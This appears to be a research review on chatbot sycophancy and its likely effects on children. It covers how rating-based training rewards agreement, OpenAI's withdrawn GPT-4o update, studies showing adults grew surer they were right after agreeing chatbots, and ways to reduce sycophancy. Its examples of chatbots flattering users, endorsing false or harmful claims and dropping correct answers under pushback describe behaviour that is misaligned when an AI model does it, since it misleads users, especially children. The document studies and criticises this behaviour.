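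A better experiment would keep the chatbot's tone the same and vary only how it responds to the child's opinion. Before the child meets the chatbot, researchers would ask her yes-or-no questions about animals until they had six she got right and six she got wrong. She would then tell the chatbot her 12 answers, one at a time, and it would respond in one of four ways.

| The child's chatbot | Agrees with her | Is right |
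|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Always disagrees | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Answers honestly | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Adds a fact but doesn't judge her answer | No verdict | No verdict |

The chatbot that always agrees and the one that always disagrees are equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain any difference in how much children trust them. The fourth chatbot provides a baseline, which the experiments with the blicket expert lacked. Its extra facts must not give away the answer. All four should use the same voice and number of words, and a researcher could check each reply before the child hears it, as Kim and colleagues did.

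The children should be about six, eight and ten years old, to cover the ages at which they start to recognise gullible speakers and to favour people who defer to them. The results for six- and eight-year-olds could also be compared with those from Uppsala.

The researchers would measure trust in several steps.

1. Before and after each reply, the child rates how sure she is of her answer, from 1 to 4. This shows whether agreement makes her more confident than hearing no verdict does.
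2. She gets a few minutes with a picture book that contains the answers, alongside other toys. The researchers time how long she spends checking.
3. She hears questions about unfamiliar animals and chooses whether to ask her chatbot or her parent, who is waiting by a phone. This repeats the Uppsala choice.
4. Her chatbot and a new one give different answers about other unfamiliar animals, and she says which is right. This is the endorse question.
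5. The researchers show her the correct answers to the original 12 questions and then repeat the third and fourth steps with new animals.
6. They ask whether her chatbot would still have agreed if she had given the opposite answer.

The fifth step would show whether children judge a chatbot by their own beliefs or by the truth. A child who relies on her own beliefs will at first rate the chatbot that always agrees above the honest one, as with the copier in the earlier example. Once she knows the correct answers, she should rate the honest one highest and rate the one that always agrees and the one that always disagrees equally. If children still prefer the one that always agrees to the one that always disagrees, they may like being agreed with, or they may be excusing mistakes that they made too. Answers to the last question would help show whether they noticed that the chatbot was only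 copying them.

Researchers also need to show the children the correct answers for ethical reasons, since two of the chatbots will have told them false things. A second visit a week later could check whether the corrections had lasted.

If 70% of one group and 50% of another chose their chatbot on a single question, researchers would need about 90 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The full experiment has four groups at each of three ages, so it would need more than 1,000 children. Asking each child several questions would reduce that number.

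A smaller version of the study could have every child use both the honest chatbot and the one that always agrees, then choose between them. If the true preference were 65% to 35%, about 85 children at any one age would be enough to detect it. But comparing the two would make it easier for children to notice that one never objects, and a child with a single chatbot at home can't make that comparison.

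A task limited to facts about animals would also leave out questions about people, which the Uppsala children often took to ChatGPT. In a second task, a child could hear a story about a girl who tears up her brother's drawing, then say whether the girl was right and what she should do next. One chatbot would support the child's opinion, another would ask how the brother felt, and a third would give no opinion. The researchers could not score these replies as right or wrong, but they could record whether the child changes their mind and whether they think the girl should apologise.

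## How chatbots come to agree, and what agreement does to adult users

Researchers have run an experiment with adults that is close to the one missing for children. Adults who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot that agreed with them were afterwards more certain they had been right, and less willing to make amends, than adults whose chatbot took the other side. They also trusted the chatbot more. Few people would need to seek out an agreeable chatbot, because the usual way of training chatbots tends to make them so.

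### How ratings come to reward agreement

A company first trains a model to continue text, then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, the company usually trains it on human ratings.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same message. If a user writes that whales are the biggest fish and asks how long they live, one answer may accept the mistake and another may correct it.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
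3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the odds that a rater would prefer the higher one.
4. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If raters choose answers that agree with the user slightly more often, the reward model will score agreement slightly higher and training will shift the chatbot towards it, although nobody intended this. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models more often chose answers that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

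The preference is weaker than this explanation may suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how much the answers in three collections of human choices agreed with the user.

| Source of the choices | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site comparing chatbots) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
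| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate, for instance when the user's factual claim was true. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

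Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. In the first two collections, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time, or odds of 1.43 to 1. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting far from the original model. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.43 to the power 1/β. A chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would then agree 86% of the time if β is 0.2, and 97% of the time if β is 0.1. With the ratings from Community Alignment, the figure for a β of 0.1 would be 73%.

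This calculation assumes that the answers differ only in how much they agree with the user. Raters also tend to prefer correct answers, so when the user is wrong, the result depends on whether raters' preference for agreement or for correctness is stronger.

Developers can also use an AI model as the rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on the scores of an AI judge told to emphasise them. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge that played those values down. Among values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The increase is small, but a company building an AI friend for children might well put supportiveness into its scoring rules.

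### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

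OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

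OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer is 0.4 points ahead. If it has two fifths, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training will push the chatbot towards flattery.

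None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. A trial that measures what users like is poorly suited to catching a chatbot that has learned to please them. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

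This is one company's early assessment of one incident, but it is unusually direct evidence because OpenAI knew which signals it had changed. Outside researchers mostly have to infer the cause from a finished model.

### How much more chatbots agree than people do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared responses from 11 models with human advice and then tested how agreement affects adults. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones.

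The models answered three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for everyday advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and affirmed 47% of the actions in the third set.

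The paper's best-known figure, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a relative difference, calling a chatbot "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the rates for the advice requests. People affirmed the user in 39.1% of cases, and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. The models therefore affirmed users 2.2 times as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points.

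Stanford University (2026) states that the 49% covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together, and it lies between the gaps of 48 and 51 percentage points. The 49% could not be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the researchers had chosen posts for which the human figure was zero. The Decoder also describes the published chart in percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above the human level.

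These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up 68% of the human replies to the advice requests and between 57% and 86% of each model's. With those replies included, people explicitly affirmed the user 12% of the time and the models between 11% and 40%. Most models still affirmed users more often than people did, but two did so only about as often as people. The human replies were top-voted comments or columnists' advice, which may be blunter than a friend's. An ordinary chatbot therefore falls short of always agreeing, but when it does take a side on everyday advice, it usually takes the user's.

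### Why tests rank the same models differently

Whether researchers count all replies or only those that take a clear position can change which chatbot appears to agree more. When GPT-5 took a clear position on one of the harmful statements, it affirmed the statement 57% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But GPT-5 took a clear position on 8% of the statements, compared with 36% for Gemini. As a share of all the statements, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed 4% and Gemini 9%.

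Sycophancy tests also measure different behaviour. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, while ELEPHANT measures whether a model protects users' image of themselves.

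One part of ELEPHANT gives a model the same quarrel from each side. In one example, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. The model responded that the teenager was not at fault. Given the mother's account, it responded that she was not at fault either. A model that clears both parties has contradicted itself, so the researchers do not have to decide exactly how much sympathy a user deserves.

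Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both their public apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and researchers use. The models were generally more sycophantic in the apps. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the app, which would turn a rate of 50% into 88%. One exception was that DeepSeek told both sides of the same quarrel they were not at fault in 43% of cases in its app and 82% through its API.

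Children use chatbot apps, but 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a review that Klem and Peters cite relied mainly on the programming interface. Published rates of sycophancy may therefore be too low for the chatbots children talk to.

Recent models, too, can still agree with users who are factually wrong. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers objected to correct answers about the climate from 15 models, and all 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. When Illingworth tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave way.

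A chatbot may also agree more as it gathers information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Penn State reports a similar effect in long conversations, based on a study of 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. A child who has talked to the same chatbot for months may therefore get more agreement than a researcher who starts a new conversation for every question.

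### What agreement did to adults

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum's users. Only adults took part, though one of the posts was by a 15-year-old girl who had told her mother that her aunt had really raised her.

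In the third experiment, participants described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to regard the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions were polite. The agreeing version affirmed participants' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did when given the same conversations.

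The table shows how much participants' average ratings differed after agreement and disagreement, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

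Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, agreement made participants 25% more sure that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, in relative terms. These effects were smaller than in the other two experiments, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels.

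Three-quarters of the participants whose adviser had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, compared with half of those whose adviser had agreed.

Agreeing in a neutral, machine-like style rather than that of a close friend made no reliable difference to either judgement. Telling participants that a human had written the reply made no difference either, although they rated those replies as better and more trustworthy. A chatbot can apparently change people's minds about a quarrel without sounding kind, and even when they are somewhat sceptical of it.

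Participants still trusted the agreeing chatbot more than the disagreeing one. In the first and third experiments, they rated it 6% to 8% higher on ability and 6% to 9% higher on integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Users of the agreeing chatbot described it as objective about as often as users of the disagreeing one described theirs (7% and 8% of written comments). In the second experiment, agreement most affected the people who thought their adviser was more objective.

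Tone did affect trust in one way. With a neutral tone, the agreeing reply scored about 0.6 points higher on integrity than the disagreeing one, on a 0-to-7 scale. The reported statistics imply that a warm tone almost eliminated this advantage. The result was only just reliable, but it suggests that a chatbot may be able to disagree warmly without seeming less honest than one that agrees.

Like Langenhoff's experiments with the blicket expert, these had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as support. The disagreeing chatbot was instructed to treat the user as wrong, so some or all of the difference could be due to criticism making people more contrite. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to maintain their position.

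The agreeing chatbot may have had its effect partly because it rarely suggested considering the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disagreeing chatbot. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether adding the other person's view to an agreeing reply would weaken its effect.

The ratings also measure intentions after a single conversation, and people do not always do what they intend. Some do act on what chatbots tell them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people aged 15 to 79 who had recently used AI. Of these, 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and about 18% of those who had said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not cover whether the chatbot had agreed with what they already wanted to do.

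### The chatbot people like and the one they learn from

Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee, each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

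People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot said they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart treat as a sign of mental effort. The ordinary chatbot's effects on liking, enjoyment and effort were close to the validating one's.

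The longer messages are better evidence of effort than of learning. People whose chatbot disagrees with them have more to explain, and may write at length just to defend the same opinion. Hall and Hart did not test what participants had learned, and feeling that you have learned something is weak evidence that you will remember it a week later. The experiment also covered only one kind of problem and one conversation, so people might come to appreciate a challenging chatbot over time.

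Agreeing chatbots have also affected adults' political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost, which is apparently describing the same experiments, talking to an agreeing chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme. The effects of agreement are therefore not limited to quarrels, where people have a particular reason to want support.

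### From adults to children

All of these results come from samples made up entirely or mostly of adults. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable sign that agreement affected older and younger participants differently, but this tells us little about children, because an effect that is similar from age 20 to 70 could still differ between ages 7 and 20. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to children than their size.

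Agreement may well affect children more than adults. Adults were more affected when they thought their adviser was objective, and about half of the Uppsala children thought the AI knew the most. Children also readily believe favourable judgements and are slow to suspect that people lie to be liked. If agreement works partly by leaving out the other person's side of a quarrel, it may work better on children, who have less practice imagining that side themselves.

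Young children also give way easily when somebody contradicts them. In an experiment like Cheng and colleagues', this would widen the gap between the two chatbots, because the disagreeing one would influence children more, for better or worse. It would be wrong to attribute that extra difference to agreement.

Other findings suggest smaller effects in children. Children are often already confident, so agreement can't raise their confidence as much. In the blicket experiments, an adult's agreement barely raised their confidence unless the adult was an expert. Agreement may also not increase trust until later in childhood, since only the ten-year-olds in the estimation game reliably gave more weight to a partner who deferred to them.

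The people around a child may also protect her. An adult who decides not to apologise after talking to a chatbot may never hear another opinion. When a seven-year-old tears up her brother's drawing, the brother complains and a parent usually steps in, whatever the chatbot said. Most of the Uppsala children also preferred to ask a parent questions about their own lives. These protections affect what the child does more than what she believes. She could apologise because her mother insists and still think the chatbot was right.

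The balance probably changes with age. A six-year-old is easier to mislead than an adult in several ways, but she is less likely to take a quarrel to a chatbot and more likely to have a parent nearby. A teenager reasons more like Cheng and colleagues' adult participants and has quarrels more like the ones they described. In one American survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, almost a third of teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. The adult results are therefore a better guide to a 16-year-old than to the girl with the whale poster. They also concern quarrels and opinions, so they are little help in predicting whether she would go on believing that whales are fish.

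## Changing how a child's chatbot answers

Developers can make a chatbot agree less. Tests on models show large improvements, but some methods also make the chatbot ignore good evidence or side against the user. Developers can also change how it corrects a child, admits ignorance, shows its sources and praises the child's work. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from studies in which children judged people or scripted devices, and none of it compares children who used a chatbot with and without the change.

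### Making a chatbot agree less

The simplest method is to add an instruction such as "do not be sycophantic" to the text the model reads before each conversation. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found this unreliable. They asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make kids smarter, and added a hint that the answer was yes or that it was no. Their score measures, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, how much more often a model says yes after the "yes" hint than after the "no" hint. A score of 0 means equally often, and 1 means ten times as often. The instruction lowered the score for some models but raised it for Llama 4 Scout, and it made Claude Haiku contradict users more.

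Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by showing the models ten worked examples of reasoning that considered what the answer would be if the user had hinted the opposite, or nothing at all. When the hint sounded certain, Claude Opus's score fell from 1.40 (a 25-fold difference) to 0.02 (a difference of about 5%). But the model has to write out its reasoning before every answer, which takes more time and computing, and Claude Haiku overcorrected even further.

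Telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic could make it side unfairly against a child who asks about a quarrel. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested disputes in which the user was one of the parties. The instruction had little effect on Qwen2.5, which still overwhelmingly favoured the user, but it made GPT-4.1 favour the other party. Depending on the model, a girl who had torn up her brother's drawing could therefore be unfairly supported or unfairly blamed.

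Another method is to change the child's message before the model answers it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into statements of varying certainty. Three models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the statements, and rose further when the user sounded convinced. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic, and having a separate model do the rewriting reduced it even more.

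For the girl with the poster, the software could turn "whales are the biggest fish" into "are whales the biggest fish?". The question would probably no longer show that she believes this, so the answering model may give the right answer without explaining her mistake. Dubois and colleagues used AI models as judges and chose questions without clear answers, so the method may work differently on plain facts.

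Training changes the model itself. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained three models for therapy conversations with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer, the therapists are supposed to respond neutrally, repeat or simplify the question, offer a hint if needed and withhold praise. The researchers first trained the models on real therapy dialogues. They then used pairs of replies to train the models to favour a reply that did not go along with a child's mistake or change of subject over one that did. Their own version of this second step gave extra weight to the words that made the rejected reply worse.

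The ranges in the results table cover the three models and three judges, one of whom was a human expert. The last column counts replies of at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from one of the models.

| Training | Replies that did not go along with the child | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27–38% | 33% |
| Therapy dialogues | 57–68% | 2% |
| Therapy dialogues, then standard training on pairs | 79–89% | 10% |
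| Therapy dialogues, then the researchers' version | 88–93% | 1% |

The standard training on pairs also made the model repeat itself more. No children took part, and an AI wrote the wrong answers attributed to them, so these figures show that models can learn to stop confirming mistakes but not whether children learn more as a result.

Training a model to resist unsupported objections may also make it less likely to correct its own errors. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving evidence. They then tested whether the models still corrected a wrong answer when given a note with the relevant facts. On one set of fact-checking questions, training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers by 33 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which it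 corrected wrong ones by 49 to 54 points. On questions about little-known people and works, the same model improved on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training for both goals at once reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Even before training, the models corrected fewer errors when the note was presented as the user's own opinion. Gemma 3 corrected 60% of errors after a reference note and 45% after the same note beginning "I think". A chatbot may therefore be less likely to correct an error when a child correctly tells it what her library book says than when it is given the book's text directly.

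Other training methods score several goals separately. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual correctness. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test in which users hint at an answer. But no method can make a model correct a mistake it doesn't detect. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) suggests that gaps in competence limit what can be achieved with weaker multilingual models. A cheap model in a toy, or one used in a language it handles badly, may therefore keep agreeing with a child because it doesn't detect the child's mistakes.

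### Correcting politely and giving a reason

When a chatbot corrects a child, it suggests to her that it checks what she says. If it gives a reason, she can judge that reason as well as the chatbot. The evidence comes from studies of children listening to people, not chatbots. Four- and five-year-olds could tell good reasons from bad ones, and when children watched one woman politely contradict another, it made little difference to how kind they thought she was.

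The main drawback is that a good explanation can also make a wrong correction convincing, and young children often give way even when they have the better evidence. How readily a child should give way depends on what she already knows. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a child is right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 93% of the time. If the child is also right on 95%, as she might be about her own pets, the chatbot is right in only half of their disagreements. The chatbot should therefore explain its correction and ask what the child has seen, so that she can defend an answer she has good reason to believe.

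Suppose a seven-year-old types that the sun goes round the Earth and asks where it goes at night. Here are three possible replies.

| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | "That's right! At night the sun is on the other side of the Earth, so it's daytime for the children there." |
| Blunt correction | "No. The Earth goes round the sun." |
| Reasoned correction | "It does look that way, because the sun seems to cross the sky. But really the Earth is turning, and at night our side faces away from the sun. Shine a torch at a ball and slowly turn the ball to see how that works. The Earth also goes round the sun, once a year." |

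The agreeing reply seems kind and accurate to her. It matches what she believes and sees, and adds something true about children elsewhere. She cannot tell from it that the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite claim.

The blunt correction shows the child that the chatbot disagrees with her. An older child may notice that this chatbot does not accept everything, but a child who trusts her own eyes may think the chatbot is wrong. The correction also doesn't answer her question, so she could easily conclude that night falls because the Earth travels round the sun, when it falls because the Earth spins.

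In the reasoned correction, the chatbot also disagrees, but it acknowledges why her idea was sensible, gives a reason and suggests something to try. The torch shows that a turning Earth would produce day and night. It doesn't prove that the Earth turns, because carrying the torch round a still ball would light it the same way. She still has to trust the chatbot for part of the answer, so it would help to suggest that she also ask her teacher. The reply is long for a seven-year-old, and the last sentence could wait until she asks.

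### Admitting ignorance

If a child claims that there are exactly a billion fish in the sea, a chatbot that always agrees would accept the claim, while an honest one would have to tell her that nobody knows. Psychologists use the term "virtuous ignorance" for admitting that you don't know something that nobody could know.

In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) asked children and adults to choose the better of two experts. For questions such as how many leaves there are in Yellowstone National Park, one expert gave an exact number and the other explained that nobody could answer precisely. Averaged over the questions, the share who chose the second expert rose from 28% of kindergarteners and 27% of first graders to 47% of second and third graders, 74% of children in grades four to six and 90% of adults.

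In a second experiment, children aged five to eight rated questions like the one about leaves as harder to answer than ordinary ones, but still failed to reject the expert who gave an exact number. The younger children's trouble was therefore not simply that they thought leaves were easy to count. The journal version, *The better part of not knowing* (2016), suggests that children have difficulty using what they know about a question when they judge an expert.

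Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, repeated the test in 2023 and 2024 with smart speakers in place of people. The participants were 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents. From about age eight, children mostly preferred the speaker that said it didn't know when the question was about the future, such as which boys' name would be most popular in three years. This preference was consistent only from age ten when the question was about a number that is impossible to know, such as how many blades of grass there are in New York State. Children familiar with voice assistants, especially older ones, were more likely to accept a speaker's answer about these numbers.

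A chatbot that admits ignorance may therefore lose the trust of a six-year-old, who may prefer one that makes up a number. It might help if the chatbot also told her something she can use, for instance that nobody can count all the fish in the sea but scientists have named more than 30,000 kinds. The "I don't know" replies in these experiments didn't include such information, so researchers have yet to test this. The chatbot also shouldn't say it doesn't know when the answer is available. For questions such as how many keys a piano has, children of all ages rightly preferred the exact answer.

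### Showing uncertainty and sources

If a chatbot signals when it is unsure, a child can tell which answers to check. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) reports three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12 on whether they notice when confidence is justified. From about age five, children were less keen to learn from a confident person if her confidence had been unjustified. Because the children chose between two people, they may have been avoiding the overconfident one or favouring the one who was rightly hesitant.

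Hedging helps a child only if the chatbot hedges more on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot hedges on 20 answers in every 100. It is right on 60% of those and on 97% of the rest, so it makes about ten mistakes. A child who checks only the hedged answers will find eight of them. If the chatbot hedged at random, she would find about two. A company worried about complaints might prefer a chatbot that hedges every time, but then the hedges wouldn't help her choose which answers to check. Hedging can also weaken a correction, because a child who hears that whales "might be" mammals may keep her own view.

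Showing a chatbot's sources helps only children who can judge the linked pages. Shtulman, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that many middle schoolers fail to recognise hoax websites, such as one about a tree octopus. A seven-year-old may take any link as proof that the chatbot's answer is true.

A simpler display could mark which claims came from the child. If she says whales are fish and asks how long they live, the chatbot could add next to its answer, "You told me whales are fish, and I haven't checked that." This would warn her that the chatbot's agreement doesn't confirm her claim, which young children may not realize. The label is most useful for claims the chatbot can't check, such as what her brother said, because checking and correcting a claim would be better when possible.

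### Praising the work that earned it

The evidence here is that young children gave more weight to praise from a teacher who praised selectively, but the teachers were people and their praise was not specific.

Specific praise can still mislead. Suppose the whale poster has six correct facts and four wrong ones. If a chatbot compliments her on each of the six, it has told her nothing false, but she will probably think the poster is finished. The chatbot should also mention the most important mistake and how to fix it. For example, it could tell her that she correctly put the blowhole on top of the head, but that the title should call whales mammals, not fish.

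This only works if the chatbot sees the drawing correctly. A confident comment about a blowhole she didn't draw would be worse than "well done". Criticism may discourage some children, and inflated praise can too, so the safest wording is probably an ordinary compliment on something she did well, followed by one thing to change. Lai and colleagues' therapists go further and withhold praise after every wrong answer. That suits a short exercise with a right answer better than a poster that took all afternoon.

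### Whether adult raters suit children

Most of the raters whose choices shape a chatbot are adults. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue that adults reward comfort, while young people need some friction to learn to manage their emotions. They imagine an anxious teenager who is convinced that nobody likes her. A chatbot could sympathise without questioning the belief, or it could ask what evidence she has. Jiao and colleagues expect adult raters to prefer the sympathetic reply because they never see whether she is coping better six months later.

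The preprint is a position paper with no new data, although its title sounds like a result. Its only data come from Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.68). That correlation concerns AI use in general, not empathy. It also doesn't establish which came first, since people less inclined to think critically may use AI more. Jiao and colleagues did not test their example on raters. Their assumption that such training is harmless for adults also conflicts with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreement made adults less willing to repair a relationship.

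The remedy Jiao and colleagues propose is also untested. It would penalize replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's. But tone is different from agreement. If a child calmly states that whales are fish, a calm "yes" and a calm "no, they're mammals" would be penalized about equally, and a chatbot that shared her excitement about a correct answer would also be penalized. Jiao and colleagues warn that a deliberately neutral chatbot could respond coldly to a child in distress.

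Their basic worry is still reasonable, because a rater who sees one reply can't tell what a child will learn from it. But replacing the adult raters with children could make things worse. Kominsky and colleagues' kindergarteners chose the expert who gave the impossible number 72% of the time. Suppose they rated a chatbot's answers the same way and training followed the formula used earlier for agreement, with a penalty weight β of 0.2. A chatbot that began by inventing a number half the time would end up doing so 99% of the time. Training an app on young users' thumbs-up clicks carries much the same risk, although choosing an expert is not the same as rating an answer.

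Adults who know how children learn would be better raters. Lai and colleagues had an autism specialist remove training examples that broke the therapists' rules. For an ordinary chatbot, teachers could choose between replies to common mistakes, and developers could check the teachers' choices by asking children the same questions a week later. This would be slower and more expensive than collecting clicks.

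### Teaching children to be more vigilant

Adults can also try to change how a child listens. *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022) describes an experiment with 80 three-year-olds in Singapore. Some children practised deceiving somebody, while the others learned about conservation, for example that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. Children who had practised deception were afterwards better at resisting misleading names for objects, but no better at resisting somebody who pointed to the wrong place.

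The improvement with names is encouraging because chatbots mostly use words. But the children learned to resist an informant who misled them, whereas an agreeable chatbot tells a child what she already thinks. Practising deception may also teach children to lie. In a different experiment, described by South Carolina Public Radio (2015), three-year-olds learned to think about other people's minds and then played a game in which they lost candy by telling the truth. They lied in about 6 of 10 rounds, while untrained children lied in fewer than 2. Such training may have practical uses, since *Theory-of-mind training improves children’s resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) applies it to warnings about strangers.

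Showing children mistakes may be a gentler approach. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* reports two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven. Children who had come across statements they could tell were false looked at more evidence before accepting a claim on a new subject than children who had heard only true ones. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers recommend talking to children about fact-checking instead of trying to remove every falsehood from what they see online.

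A child won't get this practice just by using a chatbot that agrees with her, because she can't detect the mistakes it confirms. An adult would have to provide it, perhaps by typing that spiders have six legs and letting her watch the chatbot agree. None of these experiments tested a lesson about chatbots' errors. A good test would also include correct answers from the chatbot, because a child who learned to doubt everything would reject the corrections she needs.

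### Losing the child to a more agreeable chatbot

If one company's chatbot starts correcting children, the children may switch to one that doesn't. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal carries this risk. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for it, since the adults in them were more eager to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

That comparison probably overstates the problem, because the disagreeing chatbot always treated the user as wrong, whereas an honest one objects only to mistakes. If a child is right about 80% of what she says, an honest chatbot will agree with her 80% of the time. It can also be friendly when it disagrees, and it can let a misspelt word pass while she is telling it a story.

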